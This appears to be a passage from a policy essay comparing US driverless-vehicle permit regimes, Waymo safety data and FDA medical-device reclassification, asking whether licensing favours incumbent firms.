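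Most of the scrutiny in Texas comes after a vehicle is on the road. The department can restrict or revoke a company's authorisation if a vehicle is unsafe and has caused, or is likely to cause, serious bodily injury. The company first gets time to correct the problem and can then ask for a review and a hearing. If the hearing does not take place within 60 days of the department's request for one, the company gets its authorisation back immediately.

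A start-up could meet these requirements with a few documents and insurance it would need anyway. The Texas Department of Public Safety's *Connected Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) lists emergency plans from 16 companies, about half of which develop trucks. The companies range from start-ups such as Bot Auto and Waabi to Daimler Truck's Torc and Volkswagen's Moia. A plan is only a precondition for authorisation, so the list doesn't prove that all 16 have it.

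Texas's vehicle register is better evidence. When it opened in May, Waymo had 577 vehicles and Tesla 42, according to Bloomberg's *Tesla Reveals Its Texas Robotaxi Fleet Is Dwarfed by Waymo’s* (2026). Quartz (2026) adds 317 for Avride, 47 for Nuro and 35 for Zoox. Waymo had 57 per cent of the vehicles registered to these five companies, and Avride had 31 per cent. According to Parameter, Avride belongs to the technology company Nebius, so it is not quite a small firm. The law created the register, so there is no earlier count for comparison, and the register does not show whether the authorisation requirement kept any company out.

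To register its cars in Texas, Tesla certified them as Level 4, meaning that they need no human driver in the conditions they are designed for. It had previously classed them as Level 2, which is driver assistance, according to The Next Web's *Tesla has 42 robotaxis in Texas. Waymo has 577* (2026). Texas accepted Tesla's own statement, while California would have required test miles and a permit. Tesla soon overtook Waymo, and by 17 November it had 1,507 registered vehicles to Waymo's 1,321, the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *单日新增200辆，Cybercab在特斯拉得州Robotaxi车队占比超一半* (2026).

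A registered car is not necessarily carrying passengers. Hale (2026), in *Tesla Registers 1,107 Cybercabs in Texas*, reports that riders had spotted only 518 of the 1,107 registered Cybercabs, Tesla's two-seat robotaxis, by 26 November. But cars in Tesla's service drove 608,130 miles in Dallas without a safety monitor between 22 January and 18 October, and more than that in Austin.

### The operators compared

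Florida has allowed cars without a human driver since 2019 and requires no special permit, though a robotaxi service must carry at least $1 million of liability insurance. Nevada is stricter about passenger services. The state's transportation authority approves each company, the conditions in which the company's cars may drive and the size of its fleet. The companies approved in August still need the county's consent to serve the Las Vegas airport, according to the Nevada Department of Business & Industry.

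The table covers passenger services and testing without a driver. The Waymo figures for California, Arizona and Florida are Bloomberg estimates from September, cited in *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?* (Herger, 2026). The Texas figures are registrations, from November for Tesla and Waymo and from May for the others. The Nevada figures are limits on what a company may run in its first year.

| State | Operator | Parent | Start | Vehicles |
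|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | Waymo | Alphabet | Paid rides across San Francisco from August 2023 | Over 2,100 |
| California | Zoox | Amazon | Free rides from November 2025 | Not given |
| Arizona | Waymo | Alphabet | Open to the public from October 2020 | Over 500 |
| Texas | Tesla | None | June 2025, at first with staff aboard | 1,507 registered |
| Texas | Waymo | Alphabet | March 2025 | 1,321 registered |
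| Texas | Avride | Nebius | December 2025, at first with staff aboard | 317 registered |
| Texas | Nuro | None | Houston service planned for 2027 | 47 registered |
| Texas | Zoox | Amazon | Testing | 35 registered |
| Florida | Waymo | Alphabet | 2026 | Over 250, not counting Tampa |
| Nevada | Zoox | Amazon | Free rides from September 2025 | Not given |
| Nevada | Tesla | None | Approved August 2026 | Up to 5,000 allowed |
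| Nevada | Waymo | Alphabet | Approved August 2026 | Up to 1,000 allowed |
| Nevada | Aviari | Not given | Approved August 2026 | Up to 1,000 allowed |

Texas gives some support to the objection that permits favour incumbents. It has two very large fleets and a third of moderate size, while in California Waymo has almost all of the paid market. Neither Tesla nor Avride is among the eight companies known to have held a California permit for driving without a human. But the two states have similar numbers of companies with permission to run driverless vehicles. Five passenger companies were on the Texas register in May, and six companies held driverless testing permits in California.

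Arizona and Florida count against the objection. Both have required very little of companies for years, and Waymo leads in both. Lighter rules have helped small companies even less. Tesla, one of the most valuable companies in the world, gained the most from the Texas rules. Gizmodo reports that Avride and Nuro are both partners of Uber, which suggests that a newcomer needs access to customers as well as permission to drive.

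California's rules have not driven the leading operator, Waymo, elsewhere. MATR's *Waymo and Zoox Expand Robotaxi Services Across U.S. Cities* (2026) puts Waymo's national fleet at just over 4,000 vehicles, so about half of it operates in California. Uber, Nuro and the carmaker Lucid also chose to launch their joint service in the San Francisco Bay Area, with Houston to follow by mid-2027 (Gil, 2026, *Houston, We Have a Robotaxi*). For these companies, access to rich customers and nearby engineers seems to outweigh the burden of the paperwork.

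The comparison can't isolate the effect of the rules, because Phoenix, for example, has wide roads and little rain, which suit an early robotaxi whatever the state requires. Companies also plan nationally. *Zoox Starts Tests in Houston and San Diego* (Herger, 2026) lists about a dozen cities where Zoox tests, from Seattle to Miami. If California's rules had bankrupted a start-up in 2019, it would be missing from Texas as well, so comparing the two states would understate the rules' effect. The same would happen if a company survived by testing in Texas and entered California later.

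### Trucks: a ban and its end

The contrast was much sharper for heavy trucks. California did not allow autonomous vehicles of 10,001 pounds or more on public roads until April 2026. The reasons were partly political. The Eno Center noted in 2017 that both chambers of Congress had also left trucks out of their automated-vehicle bills because of worries about safety and drivers' jobs.

Many truck developers with headquarters in California therefore tested in Texas, according to FreightWaves, which still regards Texas as the industry's centre. Mogg (2026) reports in *Texas Roads Have Become The Testing Ground For Driverless Semi Trucks* that by October 2026 some of the autonomous trucks on Texas roads had no backup driver. The ban applied to every company, so it gave large firms no formal advantage. But it required a start-up with its engineers in California to pay for a second base in another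 state, which is easier for a company with more money.

California lifted the ban on 28 April 2026, and in August it gave its first truck testing permits to Aurora and Kodiak, which are specialist developers, not established truck makers. Kodiak began running a handful of trucks, mostly near its office in Mountain View. Each truck must have a safety driver. Popa reports that trucks must also stay off roads with a speed limit of 25 miles an hour or less unless they are taking a direct route between destinations. According to the California Assembly, the rules also exclude hazardous materials, bulk liquids, oversized loads and household removals, so a start-up that wanted to specialise in tankers would still have to go elsewhere.

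The Teamsters, a union that represents many truck drivers, had asked a court in Alameda County on 5 August to repeal the rules. Popa describes the case as mainly procedural. The union argues that the DMV avoided its duty to study and publish the economic impact of driverless heavy trucks and did not properly weigh the danger to other road users. The DMV's analysis of costs to manufacturers was certainly thin. But the union is concerned about drivers' jobs, and a victory would hurt small developers too. If the ban came back, companies with an established business in Texas would lose least.

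Those companies also have a head start on California's mileage minimums. California credits up to 400,000 out-of-state miles at each of the two testing stages, according to the Assembly's paper, so a company with enough suitable Texas miles could already have 800,000 of the required million when it applies. At 400 miles per truck per working day, a newcomer with ten trucks would need the 250 working days calculated earlier, while an experienced company with ten trucks would need only 50. The extra 40 weeks would cost a company that spends $1 million a month about $9 million. With 100 trucks the difference is only four weeks, so the credit most helps small companies that already have Texas miles.

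A company that kept poor records in its early years may be unable to supply the reports the DMV requires for its Texas miles, and may have to drive those miles again. Only a company whose trucks already run without a driver in Texas can use the credit for the second 500,000 miles.

Several of the companies with a presence in Texas have praised the California rules. FreightWaves names PlusAI, Aurora and Bot Auto among them, and Kodiak's head of external affairs told Transport Topics, in *California Clears Way for Heavy-Duty Autonomous Trucks*, that the rules allow innovation while keeping strong state oversight. Textile firms similarly stopped objecting to the cotton dust standard once they had paid to meet it, but the praise is weak evidence that the truck firms want to keep others out, because a truck developer would welcome the end of a ban on almost any terms. A newcomer can still take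 the same route through Texas, which requires no authorisation for testing with a human driver and sets no minimum distance before a company removes the driver. It would need the money to run trucks there for most of a year before its California application could catch up with those of the existing firms.

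## Whether California's permits made driving safer

A permit system can make roads safer in two ways. The regulator can refuse any firm that hasn't passed a test, and it can later restrict or shut down a firm whose cars turn out to be dangerous. Every applicant has to pay for the test, but the power to restrict firms later costs them little until something goes wrong. California uses both, while Texas relies almost entirely on its power to act afterwards.

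### What 50,000 clean miles can show

If a firm drives the 50,000 miles that California now requires at each testing stage and never crashes, it can rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, only crash rates above one per 16,700 miles. If its cars crash on average *p* times per mile, the chance of driving *n* miles without a crash is about *e^(−pn)*. That chance falls to 5 per cent when *pn* is about 3, so a clean record over *n* miles rules out only crash rates above about 3/*n*.

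Human drivers do far better than that. Waymo's published benchmark for human drivers on surface streets in the five urban areas it has studied is 3.91 injury crashes per million miles, or one every 256,000 miles. A car with twice that rate would still have a 68 per cent chance of finishing 50,000 miles without an injury crash. A car as safe as Waymo's would have a 97 per cent chance, so the distance alone does little to distinguish a dangerous car from a safe one.

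The rarer the harm, the more miles a fleet must drive to show that it is no worse than human drivers. *Driving to Safety*, a RAND Corporation study (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), calculated that a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show this for the US death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. The table repeats the calculation for less serious harms, using Waymo's human benchmarks and again assuming that each car drives 100 miles per working day.

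| Event | Human rate per million miles | Clean miles needed | Fleet of 10 | Fleet of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crash with any injury | 3.91 | 767,000 | 3 years | 4 months |
| Crash that sets off an airbag | 1.68 | 1.8 million | 7 years | 9 months |
| Crash with a serious injury or death | 0.23 | 13 million | 52 years | 5 years |
| Death | 0.0109 | 275 million | 1,100 years | 110 years |

A minimum test distance long enough to prove safety would therefore shut out almost every entrant, though Waymo would cover 13 million miles in seven months at its recent California average of 61,000 miles a day. California's minimum is short enough for a small firm to complete, but driving it is much weaker evidence of safety.

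Even the figure of one crash per 16,700 miles overstates what the test can show. In the first stage, a safety driver takes over when the car is about to do something dangerous, so a clean record reflects both the car and the driver. The software also changes during testing. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, similarly cautions that a car today may differ a good deal from the one that drove the earlier miles (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*). If engineers replace the software halfway through, the new version has only 25,000 miles behind it. Even without a crash, those miles can only rule out crash rates worse than one per 8,300 miles.

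The 50,000-mile minimum catches frequent failures. A car that runs a red light once every 5,000 miles has about one chance in 22,000 of driving that far without running one. In practice, the minimum mainly guards against reckless firms.

The public may read more into a permit than this. The California Assembly cites a 2026 poll in which 61 per cent of respondents said that minimum government safety requirements would address their concerns about driverless vehicles. A trusted test can help an unknown firm win customers, as Carpenter and his co-authors argued, but 50,000 miles alone don't justify much trust.

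This is a good reason to ask for a safety case as well, since it can cover situations that did not come up in testing on the road. For a lane closed by cones at night, a firm could explain how its car detects the closure, report the results of simulations and closed-course trials, and describe what the car does if detection fails. Ten cars might meet only a few such closures in 50,000 miles, but engineers can simulate thousands, so a small firm could support its claims without a huge fleet.

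A safety case can miss hazards that its writers didn't imagine and contain flaws that its reviewers lack the skill to catch. A simulation, for example, includes only the kinds of road closure that somebody thought to add. The DMV may not see all the evidence, so it might accept a confident but shallow argument. Waymo has a formal safety review and has published the criteria for passing it, yet its cars drove into freeway construction zones in both May and November 2026.

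### Why California stopped counting disengagements

Until 2026, California's main public measure of progress in testing was the disengagement report. Each year, every firm with a testing permit reported its autonomous miles and how often someone had to switch the system off. The California DMV warned against ranking firms by miles per disengagement, saying it had not designed the reports for comparing companies.

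The score depends heavily on where a firm drives. Suppose a firm tests on crowded city streets and records 10 disengagements in 10,000 miles, or one per 1,000 miles. It then drives another 90,000 miles on a quiet suburban loop and records one more disengagement. Its score improves to about one per 9,100 miles, although its software hasn't changed. A firm that keeps testing on the hardest streets will look worse, even if its engineers learn more.

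The score also depends on the safety driver's judgement. A cautious driver takes over whenever the car hesitates near a cyclist, while a bolder one waits to see what the car does. A firm that wanted a better score could tell its drivers to wait longer, which would make testing more dangerous. It could also classify doubtful cases as routine handovers, or test its least reliable software where it did not have to report. The reports left out simulation, private roads, other states and systems below Level 3. Firms with a test track or a second base could use those gaps most easily.

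The reports also left out all driving under a deployment permit. Once a firm's best cars began carrying paying passengers, their miles no longer counted towards its score, and the DMV received no disengagement data on the vehicles the public encountered most often.

The gap became obvious on 20 December 2025, when a power cut in San Francisco knocked out traffic signals. Waymo's cars made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. Emergency dispatchers called the company 31 times to get cars moved, and one waited on hold for 53 minutes, according to the California Assembly. Until the new rules, the DMV learned of such stoppages only from social media and the news.

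Firms now report several kinds of event instead. They must tell the DMV whenever a driverless car stops in a traffic lane and a person has to drive or retrieve it, including how long it was stopped and whether it blocked an emergency vehicle. They also report total miles, crashes in the federal format, and system failures that made a test driver take over. During testing they report hard braking, defined as slowing by at least 3 metres per second, at more than 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second, on a road with a speed limit of 35 miles an hour or more. The DMV tracks hard braking because 58 per cent of the autonomous vehicle crashes reported in California from 2018 to 2022 were rear-end collisions.

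These measures are harder to manipulate because a car's sensors can record most of them, and all but the braking reports now cover deployed vehicles. But hard braking is sometimes the right response, such as when a child is in the road, and a car that fails to brake is not counted. Firms could also tune their software to brake just below the threshold. The definition of a system failure centres on malfunctions, so it may exclude cases where a driver takes over because working software has made a poor choice.

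Police officers can also issue a notice of noncompliance when an autonomous car appears to break a traffic law. The firm has 72 hours to pass the notice to the DMV, or 24 if the officer marks it as urgent. According to the Assembly's paper, the notices carry no set penalty, and the police don't have to send the DMV a copy. The DMV therefore relies on the firm to forward notices issued against its own cars.

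### Pony.ai and Cruise

Before 2026, the DMV had taken formal action against only two companies. In October 2021 a driverless test car belonging to Pony.ai, an independent start-up, hit a centre divider and a traffic sign. The DMV quickly withdrew the company's permission to test without a driver. The federal National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) traced the crash to tiny rounding errors, which could cause a diagnostic program to report that the car had lost track of its position. The driving system shut off, and the car hit the sign within 2.5 seconds.

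NHTSA described this as a combination of rare errors, so it might easily not have appeared in 50,000 test miles. Pony.ai fixed the code at once, and NHTSA accepted the fix for the three affected cars. The DMV suspended the company again in 2022 over safety drivers with violations on their records. By the end of that year Pony.ai could test again, but only with a safety driver. It has since moved its operations out of California and now works in China. The suspensions may have contributed to the move, but the Assembly's account gives no reason for it.

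Cruise was a much larger firm, backed by General Motors. In August 2023 the Public Utilities Commission let it run a paid service in San Francisco around the clock. Within days its cars blocked emergency crews and got stuck at intersections, and one collided with a fire engine. The DMV only had the legal power to suspend or revoke a permit, which seemed too drastic, so it persuaded Cruise to halve its fleet.

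On 2 October 2023 a hit-and-run driver struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car stopped, then moved again and dragged her 20 feet. Later that month the DMV took away Cruise's permission to operate without a driver. Its reasons included an allegation that Cruise had shown officials a video of the crash but paused it before the dragging. Cruise disputed this at first, but in November 2024 it admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report with NHTSA and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine.

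Cruise never regained permission to drive without a human in California. General Motors said in late 2024 that it would stop funding the robotaxi service, and it now uses the technology for driver assistance in its own cars. By the standard for judging exits set out at the start, Cruise's exit does not support the objection that testing favours large firms, since Cruise was a large firm that had every permit it needed and lost them because of a crash and what it told officials afterwards.

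The withdrawal probably did reduce the risk on San Francisco's streets for a time, since a car that starts moving with a person underneath it is obviously dangerous. But it also removed Waymo's main rival. Enforcing rules against one of two leading firms leaves the other with more of the market, even if the regulator doesn't intend to help it. The Cruise case also shows how much this kind of oversight depends on honest reporting. If the rest of the footage had never come out, the DMV would have had less reason to act.

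### The Waymo freeway order

The rules adopted in April 2026 let the DMV impose lighter penalties. It can now reduce a firm's fleet, limit where, when and in what weather its cars drive, or require a safety driver. The firm can ask the DMV to lift a restriction by submitting data showing that it has fixed the problem. The Assembly's paper notes that these penalties resemble the fleet cut that Cruise voluntarily accepted in 2023.

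The DMV soon had reason to use them. Waymo had opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025, and on 18 May 2026 its cars drove into active construction zones on Bay Area freeways. *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall* (Barmann, 2026) quotes a passenger's post describing a car going through cones and swerving around trucks. Waymo stopped freeway rides nationwide and updated its software under a recall of 3,871 vehicles. It began resuming the rides in late July. *Waymo gets regulatory approval to scale up robotaxi service across California* (Sinkewicz, 2026) reports that the company won approval in August to enter Sacramento and San Diego.

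The repair was not good enough. *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions* (Popa, 2026) reports that three Waymo cars entered a construction closure on US 101 near Burlingame on 5 November. A day later, another tried to pass Highway Patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280. On 11 November the DMV barred Waymo from running driverless cars on any freeway in the state. The order applies to Waymo's deployment and driverless testing permits, according to *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026).

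The DMV called the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety" because workers were present in the construction zones. Waymo replied that nobody was hurt and nothing was hit on US 101. It also paused freeway rides in its other markets, where California's order has no force, but kept testing on freeways with specialists at the wheel. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reports that the ban lasts until Waymo shows that its corrections work. The order was still in force on 19 November. By early December, no report had surfaced that the DMV had lifted it, but its status then is unconfirmed.

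This is strong evidence against the simplest version of the objection. Waymo is the largest robotaxi company in the country, and the DMV restricted it without waiting for an injury. This doesn't show that the DMV treats all firms alike. Pony.ai and Cruise lost all their driverless operations, while Waymo lost only freeway driving and still provides more than half a million trips a week on surface streets. But the DMV had no partial penalty available in 2021 or 2023, and Cruise's car had seriously injured someone.

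A partial restriction can also affect firms unequally. Waymo can stay in business without freeways for some months. A start-up that runs driverless trucks between warehouses would lose nearly all its business under the same order, and might run out of money while collecting the data needed to lift it. The restriction is at least a response to a fault in the firm's own vehicles, whereas every entrant has to drive the minimum mileage, however good its cars are.

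### Waymo's safety record

Waymo also has the best published safety record of any driverless service. In September 2026 it reported on more than 270 million miles driven without a human driver in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta up to the end of June. Compared with average human drivers covering the same distance in the same areas, its cars had 82 per cent fewer crashes that caused an injury, 95 per cent fewer that caused a serious injury or death, and 93 per cent fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians. The counts include crashes that were the other driver's fault.

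Waymo's comparison with human drivers is careful. It takes its own crashes from the reports that federal rules require it to file, and human crashes from police records in the counties where it operates. It adjusts the human rate to reflect the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most, and raises the human figure for injury crashes because about 32 per cent of them go unreported. Outside researchers can download the list of crashes and repeat the analysis.

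Still, Waymo chose the method and wrote the study. Its benchmark is the average driver, including people who are drunk, tired or distracted, so the study does not show whether the cars are safer than a sober professional driver. The benchmark also does not adjust for the time of day, although crash rates are usually higher late at night. The figures for serious harm rest on very few events. Over 220.6 million miles up to March 2026, Waymo's cars had three crashes with a serious injury or death, compared with about 50 expected at the human rate. The reduction is large even allowing for chance, which could put the true figure anywhere from roughly 83 to 99 per cent.

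Deaths are so rare that nobody can yet say with confidence how Waymo's fatality rate compares with that of human drivers, even though Waymo has driven more than any start-up could hope to. At the national rate, human drivers would have about three deaths in 270 million miles. All autonomous vehicle companies together reported two deaths to NHTSA between 2021 and June 2026.

Other analyses agree with Waymo's, but none is fully independent of the company. A peer-reviewed study by Waymo's own researchers found 85 per cent fewer serious-injury crashes and 92 per cent fewer pedestrian crashes over 56 million miles, according to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good*. Jonathan Slotkin, a neurosurgeon from outside the company, analysed Waymo's published data on nearly 100 million miles and found 91 per cent fewer crashes with serious injuries or worse, according to eWeek's *Waymo’s Driverless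 Cars Cut Serious Crashes by 91%* (2025).

The best check comes from insurance claims. A study by the reinsurer Swiss Re covered 25 million miles driven by Waymo's cars, and found 88 per cent fewer liability claims for property damage and 92 per cent fewer for bodily injury than with human drivers. Claims data don't depend on police reports, and an insurer loses money if it misjudges a risk. The study also compared Waymo with people driving the newest cars, a harder standard than the average vehicle. But Waymo took part in the study, which covers less than a tenth of the miles its cars have now driven.

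These findings don't contradict the freeway order, because Waymo's human benchmark excludes freeways. A car can be much safer than human drivers on city streets and still handle a closed freeway lane badly. Without a freeway benchmark, it is also hard to tell whether the order reduced harm overall. The order protects construction workers from Waymo's cars, but some passengers will make the same trip with a human driver, who may be more likely to crash.

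### Whether the permits deserve the credit

Waymo's good safety record does not show that California's permits made its driving safer, because the company might have been just as careful without them. Total crash counts don't show it either. Companies have reported 1,352 crashes in California, 435 in Arizona and 237 in Texas, but much of the difference comes from how far the cars drove in each state.

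Waymo's rates for each city are more useful because the company operates under strict rules in California and lighter ones in Arizona and Texas. The table gives crashes with any reported injury up to March 2026.

| Area | Waymo miles (millions) | Waymo crashes per million miles | Human crashes per million miles | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco Bay Area | 67.1 | 0.70 | 7.25 | 90% |
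| Los Angeles | 51.8 | 0.91 | 2.42 | 62% |
| Phoenix | 80.6 | 0.57 | 2.03 | 72% |
| Austin | 15.8 | 0.70 | 3.35 | 79% |
| Atlanta | 5.4 | 0.93 | 6.60 | 86% |

Supporters and opponents of permits could both cite the same table, using different measures. With the areas combined, Waymo has 0.79 injury crashes per million miles in California and 0.61 elsewhere, so its rate is about 30 per cent higher under California's strict rules. But compared with local human drivers, Waymo has 85 per cent fewer injury crashes in California and 75 per cent fewer elsewhere. San Francisco accounts for most of this reversal, because human drivers there crash so often.

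Neither reading isolates the effect of the permits. Waymo develops its driving system for the whole country, so if California's requirements made it safer, passengers in Phoenix would benefit too, and the comparison would miss that improvement. The freeway pause, for example, applied nationwide. The comparison also leaves out any firm that California kept off its roads, and keeping such firms off is how a permit would prevent the most harm if it works.

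None of the studies described here separates the effect of permits from the quality of the company. The main evidence that California's permits made driving safer is therefore the Pony.ai, Cruise and Waymo cases, in which the DMV stopped cars that had already shown a fault. The 50,000-mile minimum is too new to have produced comparable evidence.

Tesla may eventually provide a better test, because it runs cars without safety monitors in Texas but has no permit to do so in California. If those cars injure people more often than Texan drivers do, California's rules probably prevented some injuries by keeping them out. Tesla's cars had driven 608,130 unmonitored miles in Dallas by mid-October, which is too few to tell. Even with no injury crashes, they would need 767,000 miles to show that they were no worse than the average driver in Waymo's benchmark.

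## Medical devices: what happened when US requirements were relaxed

States differ in so many ways that comparing their rules for driverless cars reveals little about the rules' effects. Medical devices allow a cleaner comparison, because the FDA divides them into thousands of types and sometimes relaxes its requirements for one type but not for a similar one. In 1994, it announced lighter requirements for contact lenses that people take out at night, but not for lenses they can sleep in. If premarket review keeps firms out, the change should have brought more new firms into daily-wear lenses than into overnight ones. *Regulating the Innovators* (Rogers 2025) makes such comparisons for more than a hundred types of device.

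### Three classes of risk

Since 1976 the FDA has sorted devices into three classes. Class I covers low-risk products such as tongue depressors. Their makers generally have to register with the FDA and follow basic rules, but about nine in ten types of Class I device need no review before sale.

Class II covers moderate-risk devices and includes more than half of all device types. The usual route to market is 510(k) clearance, which requires the firm to show that its device is substantially equivalent to a predicate, a device already on the market. Only a small share of these applications include data from patients.

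Class III is for devices that pose a high risk or about which too little is known. These devices need premarket approval, which generally requires the firm to run clinical trials showing that the device is safe and works. About 2 per cent of device types are in Class III. In 2009 the FDA approved 15 original applications for premarket approval and cleared about 3,000 devices through the 510(k) route.

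A markedly new device starts in Class III unless its maker persuades the FDA to place it in a lower class through a De Novo request. As evidence about a type of device accumulates, the FDA can also move the whole type down a class. This down-classification changes the requirements for every firm that makes such a device.

### What the review costs

The official fees are modest by industry standards. For the year to September 2027, a 510(k) application costs $28,653 and a premarket approval application $636,732, according to the FDA's *Medical Device User Fee Amendments (MDUFA)*. A firm with sales of $100 million or less can pay a quarter of those amounts, $7,163 and $159,183. Most establishments also pay $13,785 a year to register, though the FDA may waive this for a small firm in financial hardship after its first registration. The FDA's *Medical Device User Fee Amendments FY2028-2032 (MDUFA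 VI)* reports that 51 per cent of firms submitting a 510(k) in fiscal 2025, and 81 per cent of those making a De Novo request, qualified for the lower rates as small businesses.

The most cited estimate of the full cost comes from a survey of 204 companies by Makower, Meer and Denend (2010), *FDA Impact on U.S. Medical Technology Innovation*. These firms spent an average of $31 million to bring a 510(k) device from concept to clearance, including $24 million on stages that depended on the FDA or related to it. For a device that needed premarket approval, the average total was $94 million, including $75 million on those stages. Most of the firms were small and at an early stage, with a median of 33 employees.

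Both of the smaller figures include clinical trials. A careful firm would run some trials even if no law required them, so $24 million is more than it would save if the FDA disappeared. The survey's estimates were calculated by multiplying the number of months firms reported for each stage by their monthly spending. The 510(k) process itself cost more than $520,000 a month and took an average of 10 months from filing to clearance, for a total of over $5 million.

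A device manufacturers' association, the National Venture Capital Association and several state industry groups supported the survey. Its lead author ran a device company and was a partner at a venture capital firm. About 31 per cent of the manufacturers' association's members took part, as did perhaps 17 per cent of the venture-backed companies that might have received the questionnaire. Makower and colleagues accept that firms with complaints may have been more likely to answer, though some told them they had not answered for fear of retribution from the FDA. They also think the reported costs were high because the sampled firms had novel products that needed clinical data. A routine 510(k) application for a slightly altered device would presumably cost far less. An FDA spokesman criticised the low response rate and said the survey's comparison with Europe was not like for like, because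 firms approach the FDA earlier in development, according to FDAnews' *FDA Slams Study That Accuses It of Stifling Device Innovation* (2010).

*Estimated Cost of Developing a Therapeutic Complex Medical Device in the US* (Sertkaya, DeVries and colleagues, 2022), a later study with some authors from the US health department, put the cost of a complex new device at $522 million, including failed projects and the cost of capital. Nonclinical development accounted for 85 per cent of that, and the FDA's submission and review stage for only 0.5 per cent, or about $2.6 million. The remaining $76 million or so is close to the survey's $75 million, but this may be a coincidence because the two studies count costs very differently.

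The discount for small firms therefore does little to reduce the main burden. It saves about $21,500 on a 510(k) application, less than 0.1 per cent of $24 million. Moving a device type from Class III to Class II could save a firm about $51 million on the survey's figures.

### How the comparison works

Rogers's results differ between versions. ProMarket's *For the FDA Fewer Regulations Can Create Safer Products* (2023) reported that moves from Class III to II attracted 1,000 per cent more new manufacturers and cut procedure prices by roughly 35 per cent. Conference slides by Rogers reported a tenfold rise in entry, but a fall in prices, of 25 per cent, only for moves from Class II to I. The December 2025 version, used here, reports a smaller rise in entry and, like the slides, no fall in prices after moves from Class III to II.

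Economists call the method difference-in-differences. Suppose firms file 8 patents a year for a type of device before the FDA relaxes the requirements for it and 22 a year afterwards, while patents for a similar type that stays in its class rise from 8 to 10 a year. Two of the 14 extra patents would probably have been filed anyway, so the estimated effect is 12 a year. Rogers makes a separate comparison for each type with relaxed requirements and then pools them, a design called stacked. That way, a type whose requirements were relaxed in 1994 can't serve as the unrelaxed comparison for a type whose requirements were relaxed in 2007.

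The study covers 12 device types that the FDA moved from Class III to II on its own initiative, including soft contact lenses, spinal fusion implants, digital mammography machines and devices that break up kidney stones with shock waves. It also covers about 120 types that moved from Class II to I in 1996 and 1998, such as hospital beds and ventilator tubing. Rogers leaves out moves that manufacturers had petitioned for, because a firm may petition when it has a product ready. Patents for the petitioned types jumped in the same year as the announcement.

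Rogers uses three comparison groups. The preferred one matches each relaxed type with the two never-relaxed types that were most similar to it over the previous five years. The second contains devices for similar ailments, such as overnight contact lenses for daily ones. The third contains types that the FDA relaxed only after the study period. For a decade before the changes, patents and entry followed similar trends in the relaxed and matched types, so the FDA does not seem to have picked markets that were already growing quickly.

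The table shows average results per device type per year, using the matched group. Class I devices need no submission, so the FDA has no comparable count of them.

| Outcome | Class III to II: before | Change | Class II to I: before | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patents filed | 8.3 | +11.6 | 16.5 | +10.4, not significant |
| Devices submitted to the FDA | 0.95 | +3.0 | No data | No data |
| Firms submitting their first device of any type | 0.07 | +0.42 | No data | No data |
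| Experienced firms new to the type | 0.28 | +1.38 | No data | No data |
| New firms filing patents | 3.9 | +6.4 | 7.5 | +5.4 |
| Price of a linked procedure | $1,653 | No clear change | $147 | 32% lower |
| Reported hospitalisations | 0.25 | +3.0 | 0.14 | −1.8 |

### Who entered when Class III became Class II

Patents and device submissions rose by 140 to 315 per cent after types of device were moved from Class III to Class II. Later inventors cited the new patents more often, and the stock market valued them more highly. Submissions jumped at once while patents rose gradually, so some firms had probably been holding back finished products, or selling them in Europe, until the American requirements became cheaper to meet.

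After the US relaxed its requirements, firms that had never submitted a device to the FDA entered the market about 600 per cent more often. The increase is so large because almost none had entered before. A typical device type went from attracting one such firm every 14 years to one every two years.

For every new firm that the change attracted, about three experienced firms from other parts of the industry also entered. First-time firms' share of entrants barely changed, from 20 per cent before the change to 23 per cent after it. Class III review had been protecting the few firms already making a particular device, from established companies as much as from start-ups. In Rogers's account, for example, the change for soft contact lenses led to a patent worth $930 million and helped the rise of Acuvue, a Johnson & Johnson brand.

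Inexperienced firms still had the largest proportional gain. Rogers measures experience by adding up the days a firm has spent waiting for FDA decisions on its earlier devices. Submissions rose by about 850 per cent among the least experienced quarter of firms and by about 50 per cent among the most experienced. This fits Carpenter's model, in which a regulator takes longer over firms it does not know. However, the least experienced firms started with very few submissions, so an increase of 850 per cent does not necessarily mean many more devices.

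Patents also rose most among the smallest firms. But Rogers has asset figures only for publicly traded companies, which file about a quarter of the patents. The smallest firms in this comparison are therefore small public companies, and a university spin-off would not appear. Firm size is not correlated with FDA experience in these data, which suggests that money and familiarity with the FDA are separate advantages.

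The 20 new makers of spinal implants that Rogers checked were young companies, not large companies under new names. Only one was a subsidiary. Half of the 20 had been founded in 2011 or later, and larger firms bought only two of them over the next 13 years. This is a small sample from one unusually inventive field.

### Weaker evidence for Class II to Class I

Ending 510(k) review had a smaller effect. The number of new firms filing patents rose by 72 per cent, while entry by experienced firms did not rise significantly. A firm that files a patent may never sell a device, so this is weaker evidence of competition than the number of submissions for higher-risk device types.

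The 72 per cent estimate also depends on the statistical method. With the matched group, the effect is statistically significant in two of the four models that Rogers tries. In a model designed for counts, the effect is smaller and could be due to chance, and it disappears with the other two comparison groups.

Procedures using devices whose requirements were relaxed probably became cheaper, but by how much is uncertain. Rogers reports a fall of 32 per cent, but the estimate is on a logarithmic scale and means a fall of about 27 per cent. It covers 15 device types and uses insurers' payments for whole procedures, because there are no good records of what hospitals paid for devices in the 1990s. A language model matched the devices to procedures. When Rogers used matches made by human coders, which covered 48 device types, the fall was about 13 per cent.

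The contrast with the higher-risk devices makes some sense because hospital beds and blood tests are fairly standard products, so new sellers compete on price. Makers of spinal implants can compete by offering a different product, and the implant is only part of the bill for an operation.

### What happened to injuries

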